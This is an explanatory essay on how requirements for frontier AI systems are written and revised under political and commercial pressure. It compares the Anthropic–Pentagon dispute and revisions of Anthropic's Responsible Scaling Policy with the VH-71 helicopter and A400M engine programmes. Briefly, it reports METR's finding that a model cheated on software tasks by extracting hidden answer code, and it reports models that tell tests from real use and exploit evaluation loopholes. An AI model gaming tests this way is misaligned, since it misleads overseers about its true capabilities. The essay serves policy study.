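# How requirements for frontier AI systems are set and changed under political and industrial pressure

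## What a requirement for an AI system consists of, and who sets it

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, such as OpenAI's GPT series and Anthropic's Claude. A requirement is a written statement of a property that the system or its supplier must have, made binding by a contract, a policy or a public commitment. Developers set some requirements for themselves when they publish the conditions under which they will train or release a model. Government buyers set others in contracts, and political leaders do so in orders to their officials.

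Engineers wrote requirements for aircraft, spacecraft and medical devices before they wrote them for AI. The International Council on Systems Engineering's *Guide to Writing Requirements* (INCOSE, 2023) defines a requirement as an "agreed-to obligation" to perform some function or possess some quality. The parties can reopen what they have agreed, and in AI they have recently done so in public. In February 2026 the US Department of War (the name the Department of Defense has used since September 2025) labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk after the company refused to drop two limits on military use of Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal with the department within hours and was amending the terms within days. The procurement-law scholar Tillipman (2026) calls this way of making rules "regulation by contract" in *Military AI Policy by Contract*.

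### The five parts of a requirement

A testable requirement has five parts: the property demanded, the measure, the level that counts as a pass, the evidence the buyer will accept, and the consequence of failure. US rules for buying services have a similar list. *Subpart 37.6* of the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's main rulebook for contracts, requires a performance-based contract to include a statement of the work, measurable standards, a method of assessing the contractor against them and, where appropriate, incentives.

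An invented case makes the parts easier to see. A government agency wants a coding model for the staff who defend its networks, and the first draft of the contract reads: "The model must be safe for cyber work." NASA's *How to Write a Good Requirement*, a checklist for engineers, has "safe" on its list of unverifiable terms, along with "robust" and "user-friendly". The trouble is easy to see here. The sentence could mean that the model will not help anyone attack other people's computers, that the code it writes has no security holes, or that it stays inside the systems it has permission to touch. Suppose the agency cares most about the first. A testable version might look like this:

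| Part | Text in the invented contract |
|---|---|
| Property | The model shall refuse requests for attack code against systems outside the agency's network. |
| Measure | The number of requests, out of 500 that outside testers write and the supplier never sees, on which the model supplies code that works in a test network. Tampering with the test counts as a failure. |
| Level | At most 1 of the 500. |
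| Evidence | A report from a laboratory independent of the supplier, which tests the exact version, tools and instructions that staff will use, and tests again for each new version. |
| Consequence | A version that fails stays switched off, and the agency withholds the fee until a version passes. |

The limit is set at one failure in 500 requests because a model with a true failure rate of 1 per cent would average five failures, and would have one or none only about 4 per cent of the time. A pass is therefore fair evidence that the true rate is below 1 per cent. If the limit were two, the same model would pass about 12 per cent of the time, which is too often to rule out a 1 per cent rate. This reasoning assumes that the 500 requests resemble what real attackers would send, which nobody can guarantee. Even at a true rate of 1 in 500, an attacker who makes a hundred independent attempts has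 about an 18 per cent chance of getting something that works.

If a contract leaves out the property and requires only a test score, it doesn't specify what the score is supposed to measure. When the test is no longer useful, neither side can tell whether a new one is equivalent.

Of the parts of a requirement, the measure can go most wrong without anyone noticing. METR (2026), an organisation that tests what AI models can do, tried in June to estimate the "time horizon" of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, meaning the length of software task, measured by how long it takes a human, that the model completes half the time. The model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that gave away the expected answer. METR's usual method counts cheating as failure, which gave an estimate of 11.3 hours. Excluding those attempts gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours,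 and counting them as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR regards none of the three as a robust measurement. If a rule barred the release of any model with a horizon above 24 hours but didn't specify how to score cheating, this model would pass or fail on the same test data depending on the scoring method used.

If a requirement doesn't state the level of performance it demands, a test result can't show whether the system meets it. If testers report three failures in 500, the supplier might call that excellent and the agency might call it alarming, with nothing in the contract to settle the disagreement. Under *37.603 Performance standards*, another part of the FAR, standards must therefore set the performance level the government requires.

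If the contract does not specify what evidence is required, the buyer may have to rely on the supplier's word. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) gives the example of a developer's summary stating that a model poses low risk to critical infrastructure "per our evaluation". To check such a claim, a reader needs the evaluation's scope, method and scoring criteria, and the testers' qualifications. The paper finds that the method is typically vague and the testers internal. Outside testing helps, but its independence varies. METR worked on GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI's communications and legal staff approval over the published post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but still warns readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

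A statement is a goal rather than a requirement if failing to meet it has no consequence. Requirement writers mark the difference with the verb. NASA, for example, uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for goals.

### Four kinds of requirement

A model that refused every request would pass the invented refusal test but be useless to the agency's defenders. The contract therefore needs a second statement, perhaps that the model shall find at least 80 of 100 flaws that testers have planted in the agency's code. This is a *capability requirement*, which sets what the system must be able to do, or how well. The refusal test is a *safety requirement*, which concerns safeguards, testing or limits that must be in place before anyone trains the system further, releases it or uses it. The two requirements are in tension because whatever makes a model better at finding flaws probably also makes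 it better at exploiting them.

A *use restriction* is a contract term a supplier imposes to forbid the customer certain uses of the model. Anthropic's two restrictions cover mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon responded by demanding "any lawful use", a contract term that lets the government use a model for any purpose the law allows, regardless of the supplier's policy.

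An *origin requirement* is a requirement that a given country make or control the system or its parts. Testing the model's behaviour cannot show whether it meets this requirement; an assessor has to check who trained the model, what it was trained on, and who owns the company. INCOSE advises engineers to keep requirements on a system separate from requirements on its supplier, because each needs different evidence, but AI policy documents often present the two together.

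### Why frontier models are hard to specify

A helicopter maker can design for the range a buyer asks for, but the developer of a frontier model learns much of what the model can do only after training it. In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) launched Project Glasswing, a programme to secure critical software, because of capabilities it had "observed" in Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had already trained. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, the model had no training on security tasks, and its skill at them grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) instead expresses a suspicion that the gains came from explicit reinforcement learning, in which a developer rewards a model for success at a chosen kind of task. If that is right, Anthropic could have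 foreseen the direction of the change, but only testing could show how far it would go.

Tests have trouble keeping up with models. Britain's AI Security Institute has tracked models' cyber skills since 2023, moving from questions in a chat window to hacking puzzles and then to simulated attacks as each kind of test became too easy. Two years before Mythos Preview, the best models could barely manage beginners' tasks. A contract that set its required level using the tests of that time would no longer distinguish between models. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) also describes how models have become more likely to tell a test from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability can stay hidden until after release.

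Each new version of a model reopens the question of whether it complies with a buyer's requirements. By the autumn of 2026 the Glasswing programme was offering Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Mythos 5.1, along with "new models moving forward". *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), a paper by a US Navy officer, shows how badly such changes fit military procedure. A Pentagon memorandum of January 2026 calls for the latest models on the department's networks within 30 days of public release. The security authorisation that software needs before it can run there routinely takes three to six months, so a model could be out of date before it is authorised.

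A third difficulty is that standards for managing risk begin from a product's intended use, and a general-purpose model has no single one. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, point out that what such a system can do depends on the prompt, the attached tools and the surrounding software, and that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse it. The same prompt can also produce different answers on different runs. *Software Engineering for Large Language Models* (2025) concludes that demanding identical outputs is often unrealistic, which is why the invented contract limits the number of failures rather than forbidding them.

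Requirements can still be specified, but someone has to do the work. *Moving Beyond Pilot Programs to Codify and Expand Continuous AI Benchmarking*, an undated Federation of American Scientists memo by one of its fellows, argues that the US defence department lacks standardised, enforceable safety benchmarks for AI, and proposes tests both before a contract is awarded and after deployment. Courtney adds that the armed services share no standard for how much evidence is enough. If the Air Force certified a model for monitoring aircraft engines, the Navy would not have to give that certificate any weight when adapting the model to ships' turbines.

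### Who sets requirements, and how far each instrument binds

Developers write *safety frameworks*, published policies that tie safeguards to levels of dangerous capability. The level at which a framework requires stronger safeguards is a *capability threshold*. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated a framework in 2025. The best known of these are Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. Most of the commitments in these frameworks remain voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have started to write parts of them into law. Where no law applies, the developer writes the framework, judges its own compliance and can rewrite the framework later. The main pressure on it to keep its commitments is the damage to its reputation if it publicly breaks them.

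Buyers set requirements through solicitations, which invite bids, and through contract clauses. A solicitation does not oblige a company to supply anything until it signs a contract. A signed clause binds only the parties, and it reaches other companies only through *flow-down*, the contractor's duty to impose contract terms on its own suppliers. Tillipman explains that the remedies in a dispute depend on the type of agreement. Under an ordinary FAR contract, a company that disagrees with the government must usually keep working and seek relief afterwards, most often in money. Many of the Pentagon's AI deals appear to be "other transaction" agreements, which fall outside the FAR, so the parties have only the remedies they negotiated. Anthropic's prototype agreement of July 2025, with a ceiling of $200 million, was one of these. Claude also reached classified networks inside a system from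 the contractor Palantir, where a separate commercial agreement may govern what the developer can forbid. In Tillipman's view, enforcement in practice depends less on the contract's wording than on the technical controls the supplier keeps once the model is running.

Governments also use orders and memoranda. These bind officials ranked below the signer, and they affect suppliers once those officials write the content into contracts. The January memorandum, from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth, also set up a monthly "Barrier Removal Board" that can waive any requirement not set by statute, which ranks above a memorandum. The annual defence act for 2026, which became law in December 2025, requires the department to produce a policy on AI cybersecurity and a framework for assessing models, and the board cannot waive either obligation. But statutory requirements can take a long time to put in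 place. Courtney expects the assessment framework only by June 2027, too late for the projects that the memorandum has already started.

### How pressure arrives

The most direct way to set a requirement is for a political leader to order it. In a memorandum, Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Its existing arrangements with Anthropic then conflicted with policy.

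An order may carry a threat of exclusion. A *supply chain risk designation* is a formal finding that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its contracts and subcontracts. Its effect can spread well beyond the company it names, since all other suppliers learn what might happen if they refuse an order.

Rivals put pressure on a developer through the models they release and the contract terms they accept. A developer that holds a model back for more safety work has more to lose once a competitor has released something similar. The Pentagon's 30-day rule adds to this pressure, because a rival's new model should be on military networks a month after release. According to Tillipman, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told his staff in March 2026 that he expected at least one competitor, presumably xAI, to offer the government whatever it wanted.

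Procedure and industrial policy can also shape requirements, though less visibly. Agencies often publish a draft clause and invite comments, so suppliers can argue that a term is unworkable or too costly before it binds them. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, published its AI clause in draft. Domestic firms, or politicians speaking for them, may also ask a government to favour home-built systems, as in South Korea's programme for a national frontier model.

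Pressure can tighten limits as well as loosen them. OpenAI added language against domestic surveillance to its Pentagon agreement after users organised a boycott and hundreds of OpenAI and Google employees signed a letter backing Anthropic's position.

### Growth and relaxation

*Requirements growth* means adding or tightening requirements after the parties have agreed on a first version. *Relaxation* means removing or weakening a requirement after someone has stated it. Both terms are neutral, since either kind of change can be justified. An agency that learns of a new kind of attack has good reason to add a test for it, and if it kept its 2023 cyber tests just to preserve the original text, it would measure nothing useful. A first draft may also be stricter than anyone needs. NASA has its engineers ask what the worst result would be if a tolerance were doubled or tripled. If the effect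 would be small, relaxing the tolerance saves money at little risk.

The reason for the change matters, as does who bears the added cost or risk, but the text alone may not show either. A change can also be made through any of the five parts. The invented agency could keep its limit of 1 in 500 but quietly agree to accept the supplier's own test report, which would make the requirement far weaker. INCOSE's *Guide to Writing Requirements V4* (2023) warns against escape clauses such as "where possible" and "if practicable", which weaken a requirement by letting the supplier decide when it applies.

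## Two aircraft programmes: the VH-71 helicopter and the A400M airlifter

The VH-71 was meant to be the US president's new helicopter, and political leaders pressed hard over its delivery date and performance. The Pentagon signed the contract in January 2005 and cancelled the programme in 2009, with close to $3 billion spent and no aircraft in service. The A400M is a military transport that Airbus developed for a group of European nations, whose politicians pressed hard over the nationality of its engine maker.

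### The VH-71 starts with a delivery date

In 2009 the Marine Corps squadron that flies the president had 19 helicopters of two types, the older of which had entered service in 1975. The Marines had kept adding equipment to meet new needs, which made the helicopters heavier. The extra weight had reduced their range and left very little room for further improvements, according to *Defense Acquisitions* (2011), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

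The Navy, which buys the Marines' aircraft, started a programme to replace the presidential helicopters in April 2002 and aimed to field the first ones in about 2011. The attacks of September 11 had made better communications and protection seem urgent, and in a November 2002 memorandum the White House asked the Secretary of Defense for an earlier date. The Navy moved the date to the end of 2008. White House officials reportedly wanted 2007, according to the Congressional Research Service's *VH-71/VXX Presidential Helicopter Program*, a December 2009 briefing for Congress.

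The VH-71 had to be small enough to land on the White House lawn and large enough for its passengers, self-defence equipment and the communications a president needs to command from the air. The White House Military Office, which directs the squadron's flights, passed its requirements to the Navy, and the Pentagon's requirements council approved the full document in December 2003. GAO found that some performance requirements allowed no flexibility, and it found little evidence that the customer and the developer had weighed performance against cost and time before development began.

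To meet the date, the Navy split the programme in two. Increment I would quickly supply a few helicopters that met only some of the requirements, and Increment II would meet all of them later. The Navy also started developing and producing Increment I at the same time, so factories would build aircraft while engineers were still designing them. A Pentagon assessment in March 2004 called the schedule high-risk for this reason. The Office of the Secretary of Defense acknowledged the risk and approved the programme anyway.

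Lockheed Martin won the contract with a version of the EH101, a helicopter already in production at the Anglo-Italian firm AgustaWestland. It was chosen over Sikorsky, the American company that had built the existing fleet. Bolkcom (2005) told Congress in *VXX Presidential Helicopter* that critics objected that the award would hurt American industry and asked whether "Buy American" laws applied. Members introduced bills on some of these points, but the award stood.

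### What the Navy and Lockheed each thought the contract required

A buyer and a contractor normally hold a review before development starts to check that they interpret the requirements the same way. The VH-71's review took place in May 2005, four months after development had begun. It showed that Lockheed's design fell well short of what the contract required. The two sides then spent more than a year revising the design to meet the requirements, which delayed later reviews and added cost.

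Lockheed described the same events differently. It told Flight International that it and the Navy's aviation command realised "immediately following contract award" that they had not understood the requirements in the same way. Lockheed had expected to deliver Increment I "with minimal modification" to the existing helicopter, but it faced additional modifications, safety features and tests, and the development cost rose from $1.7 billion to $2.4 billion. The magazine's sources thought the misunderstanding arose because the Navy had kept the team that chose the winning bid apart from the rest of the aviation command, which then asked for more than that bid had offered.

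So the Navy could say that Lockheed hadn't met the contract, and Lockheed could say that the Navy had added to it. This was requirements growth only if Lockheed read the original text correctly, which isn't clear from the public accounts. An earlier review would at least have exposed the disagreement while changes to the design or the requirements were still cheap.

Increment II had a different problem. The basic helicopter couldn't meet the full requirements without a new engine, transmission and rotor. According to Flight International, the new blades were 0.9 metres longer, which meant a longer tail boom and other structural changes. The programme had planned to rebuild its first few production helicopters to the Increment II standard, but because of these changes the team recommended that the Navy buy five more new ones instead.

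The VH-71 programme held its design reviews late. Good practice is to hold the preliminary design review, which is meant to show that a design can work, before development starts. Increment I completed its review 13 months after the start. Increment II still hadn't held one after 35 months, when the Navy stopped work on it in December 2007 because it feared the work would exceed the available funding. Earlier that year, an independent team from the Institute for Defense Analyses, quoted by GAO, had judged the requirements "still not well founded" and blamed a hurried start.

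### The price of the VH-71, and of not relaxing it

The Navy estimated the total cost of developing and buying the fleet at $6.5 billion in January 2005. The estimate rose to $11.2 billion by January 2008 and $13.0 billion by December 2008, or about $565 million for each of the 23 operational helicopters. The first increment had been delayed by about three and a half years and the second by almost eight.

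Unmet or disputed requirements were only part of the cause. Congress cut $212 million from the 2009 request, which programme officials expected to delay Increment II by 18 months and add about $640 million to the total cost, according to the Congressional Research Service. Navy and Marine officials also admitted to Congress that the original estimates were too low. Ashton Carter, the Pentagon's head of acquisition, blamed a "piling on of requirements", but GAO puts more weight on requirements that were too rigid from the start, combined with engineering work that came too late. GAO's explanation fits the dates better. The Navy's requirements document was more than a year old when Lockheed signed, and the first review exposed the mismatch only four months later, too soon for a long run of additions to have caused it.

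US law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress when a major programme's unit cost passes set limits. A programme that passes them faces cancellation unless the Secretary of Defense certifies it. The VH-71 passed the highest limit in January 2009. President Obama called it an example of procurement "gone amuck" in February, and Secretary of Defense Robert Gates recommended its termination in April. By then the government had committed about $3.3 billion and paid out about $2.9 billion. The Navy estimated its liabilities for ending the contract at another $555 million.

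Some members of Congress wanted to relax the requirements instead and keep the Increment I helicopters. Nine of these, including test aircraft, were at various stages of completion. The Navy compared the options in a May 2009 briefing, which the Congressional Research Service summarises. The costs below exclude the roughly $3 billion already spent.

| Option | Further cost | First helicopters in service |
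|---|---|---|
| Start a new programme | $10 billion to $17 billion | about 2024 |
| Continue to 23 Increment II helicopters | about $10 billion or more | late 2019 |
| Settle for 23 Increment I helicopters | under $6.4 billion | mid-2012 |
| Upgrade the existing 19 | under $1.4 billion | already flying |

Representative Roscoe Bartlett argued at a hearing that month for a smaller Increment I fleet. He said $1.3 billion would make five helicopters ready, and the manufacturer would supply another 14 at a firm price of roughly $100 million each. Lieutenant General George Trautman, the head of Marine aviation, had flown both aircraft and agreed that the new one was better than the old, but objected that it did not meet the White House's requirements. Officials also estimated that Increment I helicopters would last only 1,500 flying hours, against 10,000 for Increment II. Bartlett replied that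 nobody had done the fatigue testing needed to know this.

Gates rejected the cheaper fleet as neither advisable nor affordable. His case was strong if the estimate of service life was right, since the Navy would soon have had to replace it. But his decision left the president still flying in helicopters that met fewer of the requirements than the ones the Navy had just cancelled.

### The A400M's engine

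The A400M was a joint purchase. In April 2003, *Non-European Engine May Power A400M* (Agüera, 2003) described a plan for seven European nations to buy 180 aircraft for €18.2 billion. A joint purchase spreads development costs across a larger order. It also gives each government influence over the whole programme, because each controls part of the money, and ties each national company's work to its government's order. When Italy left the programme, the Italian engine maker FiatAvio left the European team bidding to build the engine.

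The engine requirement had already changed once by then. Airbus first asked for engines of 9,000 shaft horsepower, the power that reaches the propeller. It then raised the figure to nearly 11,000 and abandoned its first evaluation of engine proposals, according to the aviation news service AIN (2009). Airbus issued a second request for proposals in April 2002. The European engine companies regrouped as EuroProp International and offered an all-new engine. Pratt & Whitney Canada, whose parent company is American, offered a cheaper one.

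During the second competition, Airbus found that it could improve the aircraft by making the two propellers on each wing turn in opposite directions. This reduced the twisting force on the airframe, so the aircraft could have a smaller tail. But reversing a propeller requires a different gearbox, so the engine supplier would have to certify two combinations of propeller and gearbox instead of one.

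By spring 2003 the Canadian bid was ahead. The airframe company's chief executive, Noël Forgeard, said, "As of today, Pratt & Whitney is the winner without doubt", but added that a much lower European offer could change his mind. According to FlightGlobal, members of the German parliament said they would not support funding for the aircraft if the Canadian engine won. Executives at EuroProp suggested to Agüera that European governments should pay the price difference if necessary.

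On 6 May the directors of EADS, which owned 80 per cent of Airbus, chose EuroProp for the engine contract. *With Engine Contract, Europeans Takes Care of Own*, by the German broadcaster DW, valued the contract at about $3.4 billion. The Canadian bid had been 20 per cent lower, and EADS had given EuroProp time to revise its offer, noting the "political dimension" of the award. The directors credited EuroProp's "substantial effort" on price, and AFP's *EADS backs European supplier for Airbus military plane* (2003) reported that their vote was unanimous. DW could not establish whether EuroProp had matched the Canadian price or only halved the gap. A later history in FlightGlobal says that EuroProp had to make serious changes to meet the Canadian price.

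Airbus Military's own announcement, *A400M Engine Decision* (2003), defended the choice on technical grounds, saying that Airbus had exhaustively evaluated both bids and that the European engine met the specification in full and used proven technology. This defence has some merit. The Canadian engine was also still in development, so Airbus did not turn down a finished product. The competition had also benefited Airbus by forcing EuroProp to cut its price. A cheaper engine would have been no use to Airbus if European parliaments had then refused to pay for the aircraft.

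Still, Aviation Week's *Reverse Thrust* described the decision as an "11th-hour about-face" based on politics and price. The threat to withhold funding worked as a requirement on the engine's origin, whatever the request for proposals said. It also drew a threat from the US Congress. FlightGlobal reported uproar there, with supporters of Pratt & Whitney's American parent threatening more support for American defence manufacturers. In the magazine's view, no choice by Airbus could have pleased both sides.

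Critics of the VH-71 award had raised similar objections about foreign suppliers but failed, probably in part because the Navy had already awarded the contract. The European politicians made their threats before Airbus chose an engine, when they could still refuse funding.

Airbus had committed to what its announcement called "an entirely new design". A new engine carries more risk of delay than one already in service, and two gearbox arrangements add to the certification work. However, the reports from 2003 predate the engine's development, so they can show how politics affected the choice but not how much the engine or its control software later added to the A400M's delay and cost.

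### How much cost growth comes from changed requirements

Two troubled programmes can't show how often changed requirements are to blame, because people write histories of programmes that went wrong. RAND, a research organisation that does much of its work for the US military, studied a wider sample of 35 major US weapon programmes in *Sources of Weapon System Cost Growth* (2008). It chose programmes similar in type and complexity to those the Air Force usually manages. All were mature, though some were unfinished. The sample included aircraft such as the F-22 fighter and the C-17 transport, along with missiles, electronics and a few Army vehicles and helicopters.

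The data came from Selected Acquisition Reports, the Pentagon's regular reports to Congress on its largest programmes. *Is Weapon System Cost Growth Increasing?*, an earlier RAND study (Younossi, Arena and colleagues, 2007), describes the usual measure of cost growth, which is the cost estimate in a programme's final report divided by the baseline estimate from an earlier milestone. A result of 1 means no growth. The VH-71 was cancelled before it reached a normal final report, but its last estimate was twice its first, which would give a result of 2 before correcting for inflation.

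The researchers then sorted the cost growth in the 35 programmes by cause. Government decisions accounted for more than two-thirds of it, and the rest came from errors in estimating cost and schedule, financial matters, and miscellaneous causes. Among the decisions, changes in the number of aircraft or missiles ordered were the largest cause at 22 per cent, followed by requirements growth at 13 per cent and schedule changes at 9 per cent.

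These numbers need some care, because buying more aircraft raises the total bill even if each one costs what the manufacturer promised, and few people would call that an overrun. A cut in quantity can do more harm, because the same development cost is then spread over fewer aircraft. The US government once planned to buy 132 B-2 bombers but bought 21, and the cost of each one rose sharply. RAND's figures are also simple averages, so a small missile programme counts as much as a very large aircraft programme.

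The 13 per cent figure for requirements growth also covers only changes made after the baseline, so it leaves out requirements that were unrealistic from the start. If GAO is right about the VH-71, much of its trouble came from demands that the Navy had fixed before it signed the contract. A researcher sorting the causes might well record the resulting costs as an estimating error, because the requirements had stayed the same and the estimate had been too low. The figure is a reasonable measure of what late changes cost, but it captures little of the cost of requirements that no one had tested against a design.

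RAND's categories also overlap. The VH-71's new rotor blades led the programme to buy five more helicopters, which an analyst could count as a change in quantity or as a result of the requirements. Congress also cut the programme's funds partway through, which delayed the work and raised the cost. A statistical breakdown has to assign each dollar to one cause even when several contributed.

### Late changes that answer a new threat

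Buyers still sometimes have good reason to change their requirements after signing a contract. An aircraft can take a decade to develop and then serve for forty years, and an enemy can build a new missile in that time. The Navy started planning a new presidential helicopter in the 1990s, and if it had ignored the attacks of September 11, the aircraft would have been designed for the wrong dangers. A late change can also cost less than a new programme to replace an aircraft that is obsolete on delivery.

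In the speech that ended the VH-71, Gates warned against "requirements creep", and he also said that the Pentagon faced a "constantly changing adversary" and had to buy with more urgency and agility. Two RAND studies also allow for urgency. *Extreme Cost Growth* (Lorell, Leonard and Doll, 2015), which examined six Air Force programmes with extreme cost growth, recommends building systems in increments unless getting them into service on time clearly matters more than saving money. A follow-up, *Program Characteristics That Contribute to Cost Growth*, recommends splitting large and complex programmes into smaller ones, except when requirements are urgent.

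The VH-71 is a difficult case for that exception. Its sponsors claimed urgency from the beginning and used it to justify skipping the usual checks. The hurry made the programme years late, and in 2009 officials assured Congress that the old helicopters were still safe to fly. An urgent need is a good reason to pay more or to accept a less capable aircraft sooner, but it doesn't make an unworkable design work. The White House wanted the early date without giving up the demanding requirements.

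The Pentagon's next attempt at a presidential helicopter left room for later changes. GAO's *Presidential Helicopter Acquisition* (2012) describes the plan. The Navy would first develop new communications equipment and install it in the old helicopters, where engineers could find and fix its faults. It would then choose an existing helicopter as the replacement and move the proven equipment across. The new aircraft's electronics would have an open design, so the Navy could add a radio or sensor to meet a new threat without redesigning the whole aircraft. GAO cautioned that fitting all this together would still be hard.

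### Three questions to ask of a new requirement

When someone wants to add or tighten a requirement, the two histories suggest asking who may add it, who pays for it, and whether anyone has checked that it is feasible.

The congressional negotiators who approved the VH-71's cancellation concluded, in a report quoted by the Congressional Research Service, that the Office of the Secretary of Defense and the White House Military Office had ordered the Navy to work to a fixed schedule without giving it enough authority or money to succeed. They also complained that the process for setting requirements had failed to produce any concessions when the programme ran into trouble. A rule about who may add a requirement therefore also needs to cover who may remove one. German legislators had no formal part in evaluating engines for the A400M, but they could vote against its funding. Anyone who can veto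 the budget can add a requirement without writing it down, which makes it hard for a losing bidder to answer.

The VH-71 contract reimbursed Lockheed's costs and added an award fee. Under that kind of contract the government pays for most of the extra work, including work that results from a misunderstanding, so the contractor has less reason to refuse a new demand. The White House Military Office could insist on its requirements while the Navy paid for them. In the A400M competition, EuroProp's executives wanted governments to pay the extra cost of a European engine. If the governments had done so, taxpayers could have seen how much the preference for a European engine cost. Instead EuroProp lowered its price, which made that cost much harder to see. The engine companies may have absorbed it as lower profit, or the buyers may have paid it later if the companies had promised more than they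 could deliver at that price.

Under GAO's standard for feasibility, the necessary technologies should have been shown to work in the conditions where they will operate, and the developer should have finished a preliminary design, before development starts. The VH-71 did not fully meet either condition, even though it was based on an existing helicopter. For its successor, the Pentagon replaced firm requirements with "preferred values" for features such as range and the number of passenger seats (14), which the Navy could trade against cost. The Navy then studied 52 possible solutions. In 2011 the Office of the Secretary of Defense declined to approve the study because it found no option that balanced the requirements with cost and schedule. The decision delayed the programme, but it came before anyone had signed a contract to build the aircraft.

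The Pentagon refined the requirements and tried again. By 2020 the estimated cost of developing, buying and operating the new helicopter, the VH-92A, for 40 years was about 10 per cent below the 2014 estimate. GAO's *Presidential Helicopter* (2020) partly credits officials for keeping the requirements stable and limiting design changes, but warns that some technical and schedule risks remained.

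## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and the pledge to pause

Anthropic can rewrite its Responsible Scaling Policy whenever its own board agrees, whereas neither the Navy nor Lockheed could rewrite the VH-71 contract alone when they disagreed about what it required. In the first version of the policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to stop training more powerful models whenever its safeguards fell behind (Anthropic, 2023). The third version, effective 24 February 2026, no longer contains that promise.

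### How the 2023 policy worked

Anthropic limited the policy to catastrophes, meaning cases where an AI model directly causes harm on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the biosafety levels that US laboratories use for dangerous germs. ASL-2 covered the models available at the time, such as Claude 2. A model reached ASL-3 if it would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with search engines and textbooks, or if it scored 50 per cent on a set of tasks that tested for early signs that it could copy itself.

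Each level had safeguards for storing a model and for using it. The storage rules protected the weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because a thief who copies them can run the model without restrictions. At ASL-3, Anthropic had to secure the weights well enough that non-state attackers were unlikely to steal them and states could not do so "without significant expense". Before anyone used the model, leading experts had to try to get dangerous help from it and fail. Anthropic expected this testing to take at least dozens of hours for each topic.

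Testing takes time, so a developer can pass a danger level during training without noticing. Anthropic planned to test after every fourfold increase in "effective compute" (training computation, adjusted for better methods) and every three months. It aimed to set the tests to raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which it expected real danger. If a model fell just short of triggering the alarm, its effective compute could grow fourfold before the next test and still be only two-thirds of the dangerous amount.

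If a model's test results reached the warning threshold and the safeguards for storing a model at the next level weren't ready, Anthropic would pause training. It could resume after showing that the test had been too cautious, or after putting the safeguards in place. The company also promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, calls the commitment to pause "perhaps the most notable aspect" of the company's own policy.

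The 2023 policy made almost no allowance for rivals' conduct. Anthropic would loosen the rules only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a rogue state was about to cause a global catastrophe. A footnote stated that even if other companies' models posed a catastrophic risk, it would not be acceptable for Anthropic's to do so.

### Looser tests and a narrower security standard

After a year Anthropic reviewed its compliance and reported several shortfalls. It had finished one round of tests three days late, omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities from some tests, and not designed the tests in one field to give the sixfold margin. It judged the added risk minimal. Version 2.0, effective in October 2024, lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six and dropped the fixed margin. Anthropic argued that the three-month deadline had forced its teams to rush,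 and that nobody could yet predict a margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, but Anthropic alone decided whether the requirements or its own performance were at fault.

According to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, version 2.0 also widened the exception for rivals. If another developer passed a capability threshold, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic could now lower its own. If it did, it would have to acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate.

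Anthropic changed the policy twice more in the spring of 2025. Version 2.1, effective 31 March, added a threshold for models that could help state weapons programmes. Anthropic also dropped its promise to define the tests for ASL-4 before training an ASL-3 model, on the grounds that dangerous capabilities don't develop in distinct levels.

Version 2.2 took effect on 14 May 2025, the same month Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4 and first activated its ASL-3 safeguards. It narrowed the ASL-3 security standard's coverage of theft by employees. The standard had already excluded "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) excluded all "sophisticated" insiders, defined as those who have, or can request, access to the systems that process model weights. The standard still covered insiders without such access.

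Anthropic reasoned that the danger at this level came from large numbers of people getting help with weapons. It thought a universal jailbreak, a technique that generally defeats a model's safeguards, was more likely to lead to this than theft was, and added that relatively few employees could steal a model. The comparison may be right, but a developer can patch a jailbreak and can't recall stolen weights, and the employees the standard stopped covering are the ones best placed to steal them. The text doesn't show that Anthropic removed any actual protection, and the company promised to keep strengthening its defences against insiders. Still, the change relaxed the standard in the same month that Anthropic had to meet it.

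The standard had also changed for states. The 2023 text had required that theft be expensive even for state programmes that target Anthropic specifically, but by version 2.2 the standard excluded those programmes.

### Version 3.0 compared with version 2.2

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) separates what the company plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from what it recommends to the whole industry. Many of the more demanding safeguards became recommendations, including security at roughly RAND's SL4 level, which would protect model weights against theft by states.

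| Provision | Version 2.2 (May 2025) | Version 3.0 (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards not ready | Use interim measures; failing that, withdraw the model or delete its weights. Pause training of equally capable models until security meets the standard. | Delay only in two situations that depend on competitors. |
| Competitors with weaker safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own safeguards. | Anthropic does not promise the strictest safeguards unless competitors adopt them too or it has a clear lead. |
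| Model helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapon | ASL-3 safeguards | ASL-3 safeguards or better |
| Model helps expert teams make new and far worse weapons | ASL-4 safeguards, which Anthropic had yet to define | ASL-3 safeguards on more uses; about SL4 recommended to the industry |
| Model automates AI research | One threshold at the work of a junior researcher and a higher one at a dramatic acceleration of progress | The higher threshold only |
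| Reporting | Reports on capabilities and safeguards, with public summaries | A public Risk Report every three to six months |

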